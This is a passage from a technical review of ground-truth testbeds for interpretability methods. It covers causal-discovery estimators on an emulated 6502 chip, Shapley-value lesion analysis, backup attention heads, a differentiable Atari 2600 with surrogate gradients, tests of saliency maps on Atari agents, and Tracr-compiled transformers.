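Wang and Kording conclude that AUROC is not always suitable when causes are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, had made a similar case about the curves behind AUROC and AUPRC. But McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity alone doesn't settle which score to use. They prove that AUROC increases by the same amount whichever two wrongly ordered neighbours in the ranking are swapped, whereas AUPRC increases more for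 swaps near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a researcher who will follow up only the most promising candidates. This is common in interpretability, and it seems a better reason than rarity to prefer AUPRC here.

### How much the learned estimator proves

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard methods. Correlation and mutual information give the same score to "*i* affects *j*" and "*j* affects *i*". If causation usually runs one way, even a perfect symmetric measure would have an AUPRC of only about 0.5, which is roughly what the learned estimator achieved. All the methods used data from only two transistors at a time, so none could account for a third driving both. Jonas and Kording's conditional version of Granger causality is meant to account for this, but Wang and Kording chose faster pairwise methods because the chip has so many transistors.

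The comparison on NetSim, a set of simulated brain-scan recordings with known connections, did include slower methods. The learned estimator scored around 0.9 AUPRC on most of the simulations, while the others stayed below 0.5. It did no better than the others on three simulations whose dynamics differed greatly from its training data. It also needed a lot of training data. When it was trained on one period of chip recordings instead of hundreds, its AUPRC fell to about 0.25.

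Wang and Kording also checked whether the estimator was using a shortcut. A heat map of the moments that most influenced its answers highlighted the times when the cause and effect changed state. This is weak evidence, since such heat maps are among the methods that need testing. More convincingly, when they shifted the effect's recording so that the effect came before the cause, the estimator rejected pairs it had previously accepted.

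The larger obstacle to using this approach on a trained model is that no trained model comes with a list of true causal pairs to use as labels. Researchers could make one by perturbing components, which is much easier in a neural network than in a brain, but they would then already know the answer for every pair they perturbed. A learned estimator would help only with the remaining pairs, or if researchers could train it on one system and use it on another.

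The evidence is mixed on whether trained causal discovery estimators work on new kinds of systems. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (2024) finds that they struggle with kinds of mechanism missing from their training data, and that training on several kinds helps. In *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery*, Kougioulis, Gkorgkolis and colleagues (2026) combine varied synthetic data with realistic recordings, and report strong performance with more variables than earlier models could handle. However, in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a general forecasting model used for causal discovery without further training recovered a noisy structure. None of these papers tests whether an estimator trained on a chip could find causes inside a language model.

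### Wiring truth and perturbation truth

Wang and Kording didn't use the chip's complete wiring diagram as the answer key because it shows which transistors connect but not the direction of influence. Their experiments then gave a second reason not to use it, since connected transistors may have no effect on each other. When they perturbed transistor 134 at half-clock 960, nothing else changed.

Transistor 452 affected a large part of the chip at the same moment, because one of the transistors it influences connects directly to a clock line. But it affected only a few transistors at half-clock 832 and almost none at 704, even though the wiring was the same each time. Wang and Kording suspect that these differences come partly from the Atari's television chip, which they did not record and which exchanges signals with the processor at a fixed rhythm.

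The question of whether one transistor affects another therefore has two defensible answers. The wiring shows which influences are possible, and a perturbation shows which ones occurred at a particular moment. A method that correctly identifies one of these can be marked wrong if it is scored against the other. The missing Granger arrow in Pitfall may be an example, since perturbation labels would have counted the omission as correct if the game wasn't using that path.

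Wiring diagrams and perturbation experiments also disagree in animals. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated a worm's neurons directly and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them. The results differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because some signals travel outside the synapses that a wiring diagram records, so the diagram leaves out real influences. The chip's diagram has a different problem, since it includes connections that may be doing nothing.

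Perturbation labels, like single lesions, can miss causes when experimenters disturb only one part at a time. Suppose two transistors are both holding a wire at a low voltage. Switching off either one leaves the wire low, so the labels wrongly show that neither affects it.

### Lesioning many combinations

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) responded to the original chip lesions by damaging many parts together. They divided the credit for a network's performance among its parts using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) had introduced this use of the formula in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*.

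Imagine lesioning all *n* components, then restoring them one by one in a random order and recording how much the score changes when component *i* returns. The Shapley value of *i* is the average change over every possible order:

γ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders, *S* is the set of components restored before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score with only *S* intact. The values add up to the difference between the intact network's score and the score with everything lesioned.

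Suppose a network has two components, A and B, either of which is enough for a full score of 10. Lesioning only one has no effect because the other still produces the full score, so single lesions make both look unimportant. If both are lesioned and then restored one at a time, the first raises the score from 0 to 10 and the second adds nothing. Each component comes first in half the possible orders, so its average contribution, or Shapley value, is 5.

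But two components can have the same Shapley values while working together very differently:

| How A and B work | Score with A only | Score with B only | Score with both | Loss from one lesion | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Each adds half | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Replacing single lesions with Shapley values loses information, because only the lesions distinguish these three cases. Fakhar and Hilgetag add a measure of interaction, which is the joint contribution of a pair minus what each component contributes when the other is missing. It equals −10, 0 and 10 in the three cases.

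### What single lesions missed in a game-playing network

Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned a neural network instead of the chip. They had evolved the network, which had 19 neurons and 51 connections, to play Space Invaders through repeated mutation and selection. It received a compressed version of two game frames and chose among six actions. It played poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

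The researchers lesioned each neuron and connection separately. They then estimated the Shapley values from a sample of 1,000 orderings of the components, since testing every combination of 51 connections would take about two quadrillion experiments. In the single lesions, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, yet removing neuron 0 entirely, including that loop and its ten other connections, did almost no harm.

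Neuron 0 stood for "no action". Input neuron −4 (inputs are numbered negatively) excited it, and the loop suppressed it. Cutting the loop made neuron 0 overactive, and the player froze. Cutting the link from neuron −4 as well removed the excitation, and the player recovered. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second injury undoes the harm of the first.

A simplified calculation shows why single lesions missed the link from −4. The player scores 1 if it plays normally and 0 if it freezes, which happens only when the link is intact and the loop is cut. A single lesion to the link therefore has no effect. The link's Shapley value is the average change in score from restoring it, starting with both connections cut and considering both orders of restoration. Restoring the link first lowers the score from 1 to 0, while restoring it second leaves the score at 1, so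 its value is −½. The same calculation gives the loop +½. In the real network, the link also had a large negative value and the loop a large positive one.

Fakhar and Hilgetag say that single lesions gave "biased results", but it would be fairer to say that they measured something different, the effect of removing one component from an otherwise intact network. The link from −4 does no harm in the intact network, where the loop keeps it in check. Its negative Shapley value comes from damaged networks. When the Shapley calculation restores a component, half of the others are missing on average. Someone who wants to know how the intact network plays may not care much about those conditions.

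The mechanism also cannot fully explain why the Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron. The paper attributes the ranking to the loop, but lesioning neuron 0 always removes both the loop and the link from −4, so the neuron lesions never created the harmful case in which only the link survives.

Fakhar and Hilgetag call their network a ground-truth model because they could observe and alter every part of it. But nobody had specified its mechanism, so there was no independent answer to check the two rankings against. The best evidence for their account of the loop is that they traced the neurons' activity and found that neuron 0 took over when they cut the loop. The Shapley values helped them decide where to look but, as they acknowledge, did not show what the neurons computed.

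A follow-up, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), used Shapley values to test whether a neuron's activity shows how much it contributes to a network's output. The network was small and predicted a chaotic signal. One neuron's activity barely fluctuated, yet it contributed a lot to the output because later operations greatly transformed its signal. Researchers who selected neurons by activity would have overlooked it.

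### Backups in trained transformers

Shapley values take a lot of computation to estimate in large models. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied them to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. They found that removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic reduced accuracy on school maths problems by 14%, about as much as removing a single expert that contributed a lot.

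It takes less computation to remove a few important components and then ablate each remaining one individually again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* with GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where it has to work out which of two people receives something. Three attention heads normally supply the correct name. That name originally led the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three heads changed the lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Gong and colleagues found the backups by measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grew once those three were gone.

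The new method ranked the eight backups among 141 candidate heads with an AUROC of 0.94 and an average precision (AUPRC) of 0.56. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67 and 0.10. Random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.06, so by this measure the intact-model method was barely better than chance. The new method works only if researchers already know which three heads to remove. The list of backups also comes from earlier analysis of GPT-2 rather than from a known design, so it could be incomplete.

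Single ablations miss more in some models than in others. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined heads that push image-reading models to answer from prior knowledge instead of from the picture. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 such heads together changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single ablation changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for most of the group's effect, the figure was 35.3%. The single ablations still weakened the model's preference for its original answer, so measuring that preference can detect some effects that are missed by checking only whether the answer changed.

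## A differentiable Atari console for testing gradient explanations

Researchers can record a simulated 6502 or break parts of it, but they can't use it to check gradient-based attribution because they can't calculate useful gradients through it. These methods need testing because, as Barez and colleagues note, different attribution methods can explain the same prediction in very different ways, and some produce a different explanation after a change to the input that has no effect on the model. In June 2026, Maier and colleagues published a differentiable copy of the Atari 2600, a console that used a version of the 6502, which lets them check gradient-based explanations against the machine itself.

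### Why ordinary software has no useful gradients

A gradient is only useful for numbers that can change slightly, like most numbers in a neural network. A games console uses whole numbers, and many of them act as switches or labels.

Suppose a game moves the cannon one pixel to the right if the joystick input is 1 and leaves it in place if the input is 0. The program compares the input with a threshold, so a graph of the cannon's position against the input is flat except for a jump at the threshold. The derivative is undefined at the jump and zero everywhere else. A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, such as from 0 to 0.001, which doesn't move the cannon, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the input from 0 to 1.

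Memory addresses cause the same problem, because bytes 40 and 41 may hold unrelated data and there is no byte 40.5 between them.

Maier and colleagues leave the machine's calculations unchanged but use substitute derivatives, called surrogate gradients, where the real ones are zero or undefined.

### Building the console from differentiable parts

The cartridge's permanent memory plays the part of a network's weights, and the console's working memory is a tape that the program reads and writes. To read byte *a* from a memory *r*, the console multiplies the byte it wants by 1 and every other byte by 0, then adds up the results:

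read(*r*, *a*) = Σ [*i* = *a*] *r*(*i*) = *r*(*a*),

where [*i* = *a*] is 1 when *i* equals *a* and 0 otherwise. A list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else is a one-hot vector. The result is the same as for an ordinary read, but it now has a derivative with respect to the contents of memory: if *r*(*a*) rises slightly, so does the result. It still has no derivative with respect to the address *a*.

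Each instruction starts with an opcode, a one-byte code that tells the processor what to do. To make the choice between *K* = 256 opcodes smooth, the console could carry out all of them and take a weighted average of the results *V*(*k*):

result = Σ *w*(*k*) *V*(*k*), with *w*(*k*) = exp(*ℓ*(*k*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*ℓ*(*j*)/*T*).

This weighting is a softmax, so the opcode with the highest score *ℓ* gets the most weight, and nearly all of it when the temperature *T* is low. In the mode intended for attribution, the console runs only the highest-scoring opcode and passes the gradient back through it.

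A conditional branch either continues to the next instruction or jumps *δ* bytes away, depending on a status bit. Maier and colleagues turn the bit into a number *z*, which is 1 if the processor should jump and −1 if it shouldn't. The soft version of the branch uses a sigmoid gate:

*g* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*αz*)), soft address = next address + *gδ*.

The sharpness *α* controls how abruptly the gate switches. With *α* = 2 and *z* = 1, the gate is at 0.88. The soft address is then only 88% of the way to the destination, and a real program would crash if it jumped there.

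The console avoids this with a straight-through estimator, which combines the soft value with the correct, or hard, one:

value = soft + stopgrad(hard − soft).

The stopgrad operator makes the gradient software treat its contents as a constant. When the console runs, the two soft terms cancel and leave the hard value. When the software computes the gradient, only the soft term outside stopgrad contributes. For a 20-byte jump from address 100 with *α* = 2, the soft address is about 117.6 and the correction adds 2.4, so the processor goes to exactly 120. The derivative with respect to *z* is *α g*(1 − *g*)*δ*, or about 4.2, although the real branch has a derivative of zero.

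### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 states that one step of the soft console produces exactly the same state as one step of the hard console, for every state the machine can reach and every finite *α* and *T*. The proof covers each kind of operation separately, then extends the result to any number of steps by induction. The result also holds in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, because the console never produces a larger number. An attribution method therefore works on the same states that the hard console passes through.

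Theorem 2 covers a fully relaxed console, which leaves out the straight-through correction and also blurs each memory read over neighbouring addresses. The error in one step is at most

*C* [(*K* − 1) exp(−*Δ*/*T*) + exp(−*αm*) + *ρ* exp(−1/*T*)],

where *C* bounds the size of the values, *Δ* is the winning opcode's smallest lead over its rivals, *m* is the smallest size of *z* at any branch, and *ρ* is the number of memory reads. Every term shrinks towards zero as *T* falls and *α* rises, so the relaxed console converges on the real one.

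Over *N* steps, the bound grows by a factor of (*L*^*N* − 1)/(*L* − 1), where *L* measures how much one step can magnify an earlier error. With *L* = 1.01, that factor is around 10¹⁵ after 3,000 instructions. The theorem describes what happens in the limit and is little help in predicting how far a particular run will drift.

Maier and colleagues therefore also measured the drift. With *α* = 6 and *T* = 0.14, a fully relaxed run of Space Invaders stayed exact for all 3,000 instructions they tested. When they lowered *α* to 5, the first error came at instruction 1,216, and when they raised *T* to 0.18, it came at instruction 2. The console rounds each soft address to a whole number, so a branch goes wrong only when the soft address is far enough from the hard address to round to a different one. The gap between them is *δ*/(1 + exp(*α*)), where *δ* is the length of the jump, at most about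 127 bytes. At *α* = 6 the gap is never more than 0.31, so rounding removes it, but at *α* = 5 it can reach 0.85, which rounds to the wrong address.

Some errors took much longer to appear. At a temperature barely outside the safe range, Space Invaders ran perfectly for about 40 seconds before one memory read rounded to the wrong value.

### How well the copy matches an Atari

Theorem 1 compares the soft console with the hard console that Maier and colleagues wrote, so it can't show that the hard console reproduces an Atari correctly. To check that, they wrote two versions in different programming frameworks and compared both with xitari, the emulator that DeepMind released with its game-playing network DQN. In all 64 games, the 128 bytes of working memory and all 33,600 pixels matched in every frame compared.

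The comparison checked each frame thoroughly, but after the startup sequence it covered only 30 frames for memory and 60 for pixels, or about half a second and one second of play. A longer check would help because some code and some combinations of memory contents appear only later in a game, and the relaxed run went wrong after 40 seconds. The two versions also agree with each other, which is reassuring, but AI coding agents wrote much of both under the same direction and could have made the same mistake twice.

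The comparison also exposed a fault in xitari. While one of the games waits for a player, it shows a demonstration that takes its random numbers from extra memory on the cartridge, without first setting that memory to known values. Xitari filled the memory using the computer's clock instead of its own seed, the starting number meant to make random choices repeatable, so the game looked different on every run even with the seed fixed. The game is presumably Elevator Action, the only one of the 64 with that type of cartridge. Maier and colleagues found the fault because the pixels didn't match, while checks of the console's own memory missed it.

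Both emulators use fixed starting values, so the perfect score was measured against a corrected version of xitari. These values make the testbed repeatable, but they are only one of many sets that a real cartridge might start with.

Hidden randomness would also make causal labels like the ones Wang and Kording made for the 6502 unreliable, because two runs of this game would differ even if nothing were disturbed. Running the untouched system twice is an easy way to catch the problem, provided the comparison includes the screen and any memory on the cartridge.

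### The joystick and the cannon

As a demonstration, Maier and colleagues ran Space Invaders and calculated the gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick. The gradient was zero at every pixel. Anyone who took this as an attribution would conclude that the joystick has no effect on the screen, but pushing it moves the player's cannon.

The gradient vanished because of how an Atari draws moving objects. The program signals the television chip while the chip is drawing a line, and the timing of the signal sets the column where the object appears. The column is a whole number that selects a location, much like a memory address, so the picture has no derivative with respect to it.

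The researchers replaced this step with a differentiable position sampler, which spreads an object between neighbouring columns when its position is not a whole number. If *s*(*i*) is the object's brightness *i* pixels from its left edge and *p* is its position, a sampler of this kind gives column *x* the brightness

Σ *s*(*i*) max(0, 1 − |*x* − *p* − *i*|).

Moving a one-pixel object from column 10 to position 10.3 leaves 70% of its brightness in column 10 and puts 30% in column 11. The gradient is therefore negative at pixels the object is leaving and positive at pixels it is entering. Pixels in the middle of a solid object lose as much brightness as they gain, so the gradient is nonzero only at the edges.

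With the sampler, the whole gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon, along the edges that move. The researchers also worked backwards from the goal of moving the cannon right to find which joystick directions would achieve it. The gradient was +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which matches the controls.

This is a good check of the signs and the zeros, but there is no correct size to compare 35.7 with, because a sampler that spread objects more widely would generally give a different number. Positions on the console are also whole numbers, which is where the triangular function in the formula has its corners, so its slope there has to be set by convention.

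Maier and colleagues could tell that the zero gradient was misleading because they already knew that the joystick moves the cannon and knew which step had blocked the gradient. In an undocumented system, a zero gradient could mean either that two parts are unconnected or that a step between them blocks the gradient.

### A gradient that depends on the chosen sharpness

The console's states are ground truth, but its gradients come partly from choices that the Atari's designers never made. The branch gate is the clearest case. This table gives its slope, *α g*(1 − *g*), at three values of *α*, and the processor jumps to the same address in every row.

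| Sharpness *α* | Slope at *z* = 1 | Slope at *z* = 0.25 | Total rise of the gate from *z* = −1 to *z* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.89 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.00000004 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Raising *α* from 2 to 20 shrinks the slope at *z* = 1 by a factor of about five million without changing any state of the machine. The choice of *α* can therefore change how a method ranks causes. Suppose one byte sets a colour directly, with a derivative of 1, and another affects a number through a 20-byte branch. The branch's derivative is 4.2 at *α* = 2 and 0.3 at *α* = 6, so the two bytes swap places in the ranking.

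Maier and colleagues illustrate the effect of the sharpness *α* at *z* = 0.25, where the gradient is strongest at about *α* = 6. But the status bits are always 0 or 1, so *z* is always 1 or −1 in the running machine, and there *α* = 2 gives a slope 14 times as large as *α* = 6. They recommend *α* = 6 with *T* = 0.14 because, of the settings that keep a fully relaxed run exact, it gives the strongest gradient. That reason doesn't apply to the straight-through estimator, which is exact at every setting, so the known mechanism gives no grounds for preferring one sharpness over another.

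The straight-through estimator has always had this weakness. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which named it and credited the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, called it "clearly a biased estimator". The estimated gradient has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but not necessarily for several layers. A game runs long chains of instructions, so it resembles a very deep network. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have used the name "straight-through" for different estimators, including one that sets the derivative to 1.

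The same work interprets a surrogate gradient as an approximation to the true gradient of a system with added noise. For one branch, the sigmoid gate corresponds to a processor that sometimes goes the wrong way at random, 12% of the time at *α* = 2 and about 0.25% of the time at *α* = 6. The gradient then describes how often this faulty processor would jump, which is a sensible quantity, but the Atari's processor doesn't make these random errors.

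After the branch, the console fetches its next instruction with the exact memory read, which has no derivative with respect to the address. By the published definitions, the gradient therefore seems to stop at that address, so it can't measure what would have happened if the program had gone the other way. Blurring the read over neighbouring addresses supplies a derivative, but that derivative reflects the adjacent bytes, and the alternative instruction may be 100 bytes away. Averaging opcodes also makes little sense because they are labels, not quantities.

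Surrogate gradients can still be useful for optimisation. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the same combination of an exact forward calculation and a soft gradient in a simulator of random reactions, and finds that it works well despite the bias. Someone optimising a system can run it after each adjustment to see whether the result improved. When the gradient is used as an attribution, it is itself the result, so it needs a separate check.

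### Checking attributions by changing the machine

The natural way to check a gradient explanation of a machine made of switches is to flip a bit, run the console again and compare the outcomes. The result doesn't depend on a sharpness setting. Flipping one bit at a time can miss the role of parts that have backups, as single lesions do, but testing every bit should be practical because the console's working memory has 1,024 bits, and Maier and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of Pong at once on an ordinary graphics card, at nearly three million instructions per second in total. Calculating gradients as well slowed this by about 5%.

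They have not yet run such a test on attribution methods. They describe the work as a validated testbed and a proof of concept, and say they do not rank attribution methods or study a trained agent. The supplement contains proofs, measurements of the relaxation, and speed tests, but no ranking.

Averaging gradients over a range of inputs might work better than using a single gradient. Integrated gradients, a popular method of this kind, averages the gradient along a path from a chosen baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the total change in the input. For the branch gate, with *z* going from −1 to 1, the result is the rise in the table's last column. It approaches the correct value of 1 as *α* increases, while the slope at the end point falls almost to zero.

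In trained networks too, a single near-zero gradient doesn't show that an input was unimportant. *Null importance* (2026) tested attribution methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. When the network classified a digit correctly, its ordinary saliency map was close to zero because the gradient had vanished. Integrated gradients avoided this by including intermediate inputs where the gradient was still large.

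But integrated gradients needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects what its scores mean. *FlyHack* (2026) ran the kind of test the console still lacks, on a visual model whose connections follow a biological wiring diagram. It compared attributions with the measured effect of ablating each connection individually. It treated setting a connection to zero, to its average value, and to its value on another input as separate questions.

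The attribution methods ranked important connections highly whichever replacement *FlyHack* used, but the sizes of their scores were meaningful only for the replacement they were designed around. They also misranked many individual connections. The study covered 20 pairings of a model and a behaviour, so the ablation top-20 lists would contain about 400 connections in all. When both the ablations and the attributions used average values, integrated gradients left 127 of these connections out of its own top 40. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a replacement from a single gradient, left out 72.

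The same choice arises on the Atari. A score for a byte of memory could estimate the effect of setting the byte to zero, flipping one of its bits or restoring its value from the previous frame, and these changes can affect a game very differently.

### Why knowing the game does not explain the player

The console's gradients describe how the joystick affects the screen. Researchers who study game-playing networks usually want to know the reverse, which is how the screen affects an agent's choice of move. If an agent were connected to the console, the chain rule would give

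∂move/∂memory = ∂move/∂screen × ∂screen/∂memory.

The console gives ∂screen/∂memory, subject to the reservations above. The other term depends on the trained network, so even perfect knowledge of the Atari provides no correct answer to check it against.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) showed how easily people misinterpret an agent even when they control everything in its game. They collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 described the bright areas as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. According to one, an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when it is about to reach its target. Only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

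Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They ran the games in Toybox, which rewrites them so that researchers can change any part of the game's state. Toybox redraws the screen after each change, so the agent receives a normal picture rather than one with a patch blurred or blacked out.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a popular claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. But the area grew fainter as the bricks moved left and stronger as they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the pattern.

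This is evidence against the explanation, but not necessarily against the map. The agent may have been more sensitive to that part of the screen, perhaps because tunnels usually formed there during training. Atrey and colleagues knew where every brick was, but they couldn't infer from this what the agent had learned.

Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, gave a more mixed result. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, set it to random numbers or kept resetting it to zero. These changes made the agent play worse to differing degrees, so the map was correct in suggesting that the score mattered. But the brightness hardly changed between these conditions, so the map gave little idea of how the score affected the agent. For one type of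 map, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. All but one of these correlations are described in the text as insignificant, but three of the four are significant according to the *p*-values in the appendix.

The last explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues found essentially no link between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the maps. One type of map did show a weak link in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but the link mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies.

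The study covers two games and three explanations, chosen partly because they were interesting or popular, so it can't show how often such explanations are wrong. Its recommendation to use saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them is still sensible.

Other tools also give researchers detailed knowledge of the games. *OCAtari* (2023) extracts the objects in each game efficiently, and Jaxtari rewrites the games to provide object-level descriptions and run much faster. Researchers can use this information, or the game's memory, as labels to test whether an agent's activations contain a known fact, such as the ball's position. But they can't look up how the agent uses that fact unless the agent's own computation is also known.

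## Transformers compiled from readable programs

In a compiled transformer, the function of every attention head and MLP is documented, because researchers wrote the program that the weights come from. They have no such documentation of how a trained agent uses what it sees. Gradient methods also run directly on a compiled transformer, without the substitute derivatives needed for the Atari.

### A language with a transformer's limits

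The usual source language is RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) so that each operation corresponds to a part of a transformer. Its variables are sequence operations, or s-ops, which take an input sequence and return another of the same length. RASP has a few built-in s-ops. On the input "xacx", `tokens` returns x, a, c, x and `indices` returns 0, 1, 2, 3.

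Programmers make new s-ops in two ways.

- **Elementwise operations** change the value at each position without using any other position. For example, `indices + 1` returns 1, 2, 3, 4. An MLP can do this, because it also processes each position separately.
- **Select-aggregate operations** move information between positions, as attention heads do. `select` compares every pair of positions and produces a table *S* of ones and zeros. `aggregate` then averages the values *v* at the selected positions, so the output at position *i* is Σ *S*(*i*, *j*) *v*(*j*) / Σ *S*(*i*, *j*), summing over *j*.

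RASP leaves out some things that a transformer can't do, such as loops whose length depends on the input. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't run them.

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads each program needs, but not the weights. They then trained transformers of those sizes on eight tasks, and the best run on each reached between 96% and 100% accuracy. The learned attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, counting how often each token occurs when the input has a start marker. The sorting program needs two layers, but trained transformers with a single layer averaged 99.0% accuracy. They seem to have counted each token and produced the sorted list from the counts, which is possible because the alphabet was small.

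On three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues also penalised networks whose attention differed from the program's. These networks learned similar patterns and scored over 99%. A transformer can therefore learn the programmer's solution, but ordinary training often finds another one.

### From program to weights in six steps

Lindner and colleagues wrote Tracr, which compiles programs in a slightly restricted form of RASP into transformer weights. Programmers must label each variable as categorical, with one dimension for each possible value, or numerical, with a single dimension that holds the number. Every input must begin with a marker token, and selectors can't join two conditions with "and" or "or".

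The ban on "or" reflects a limit of attention heads. A head gives each pair of positions a score, and the obvious way to build "A or B" is to add the scores for A and B. Pairs that satisfy both conditions then get a score of 2, and pairs that satisfy only one get a score of 1. Tracr multiplies scores by 100 before the softmax, so the pairs with a score of 2 would take nearly all the attention. Lindner and colleagues prove that, when the two conditions use separate parts of the residual stream, no choice of weights avoids this problem except for very limited kinds of condition.

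Tracr compiles a program as follows.

1. It traces the program into a graph, with a node for every operation.
2. It lists the values that each s-op could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are, though it may include values that never occur.
3. It translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and select-aggregate operations become attention heads. An MLP with a categorical input works as a lookup table. One with a numerical input sorts the number into narrow ranges and returns a stored value for each.
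4. It assigns the components to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Tracr uses rules of thumb for this, so the model may have more layers than it needs.
5. It builds the residual stream by giving every s-op its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others.
6. It combines components that run side by side and writes out the weight matrices.

Between steps 3 and 6, the model is expressed in an intermediate language, Craft, in which every dimension has a name. These names later serve as the ground truth for testing interpretability methods.

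### One input followed through the layers

The program behind the earlier scoring example, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", is called `frac_prevs`. It has three lines:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives each "x" a 1 and every other token a 0.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions.

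The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input: one group for the token, another for the position, and a constant 1, which the model uses to add fixed amounts in MLPs, for example. The other two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, start at zero. The table shows the stream's contents for the input "xacx". In the first two rows, each entry names the dimension that holds a 1.

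| Dimensions | Written by | Start marker | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Embedding | `tokens:bos` | `tokens:x` | `tokens:a` | `tokens:c` | `tokens:x` |
| Position | Embedding | – | `indices:0` | `indices:1` | `indices:2` | `indices:3` |
| `one` | Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | First MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | Second attention layer | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

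The third token, "c", shows how the attention head computes an average. The head gives a score of 1 to each selected position, 0 to each unselected one and ½ to the start marker. Multiplied by 100, the scores at "c" are 50 for the marker, 100 each for "x", "a" and "c", and 0 for the final "x". The softmax turns a score *s* into a weight proportional to exp(*s*), so the three selected positions get a third each and the marker gets about 6 × 10⁻²³. The head averages `is_x` with these weights and writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 into `frac_prevs`.

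Softmax weights add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something. The marker provides a position to attend to when a program selects none. Its score of ½ is then higher than the other positions' scores of 0, so it receives all the attention.

A careless method can mislead even on a model this small. A probe trained on activations from before the first MLP will predict whether a token is "x", because `tokens:x` already holds that information, even though the model hasn't yet computed `is_x`. Ablation results also depend on timing. Zeroing `tokens:x` before the first MLP makes the answer wrong, but zeroing it afterwards changes nothing because no later component reads it.

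An attention head computes averages, so counting takes an extra step. Tracr makes the head attend to the start-of-sequence marker as well and read a 1 there and a 0 everywhere else. If the head selects *w* other positions, it outputs 1/(1 + *w*), and the next MLP recovers *w*. The program `sort_unique` uses this to sort lists without duplicates. For the list 3, 1, 2, it counts how many numbers are smaller than each one. The head outputs 1/3, 1 and 1/2, which the MLP converts to 2, 0 and 1. These are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, counting from 0, and a second head moves each number to its position.

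### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Each compiled variable keeps its own dimensions of the residual stream through every layer, even after its last use. The model therefore has no superposition, and a researcher can read its variables by inspecting activations one dimension at a time. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream would hide the variables from this inspection, but the variables would still not overlap.

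*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) describes compiled weights as very sparse, apart from certain structured elements, and trained weights as dense and unstructured. The attention heads in a compiled model either select a position or ignore it, and the model gives a definite answer. Language models instead output probabilities, and their circuits often contain components that make some tokens slightly more or less likely.

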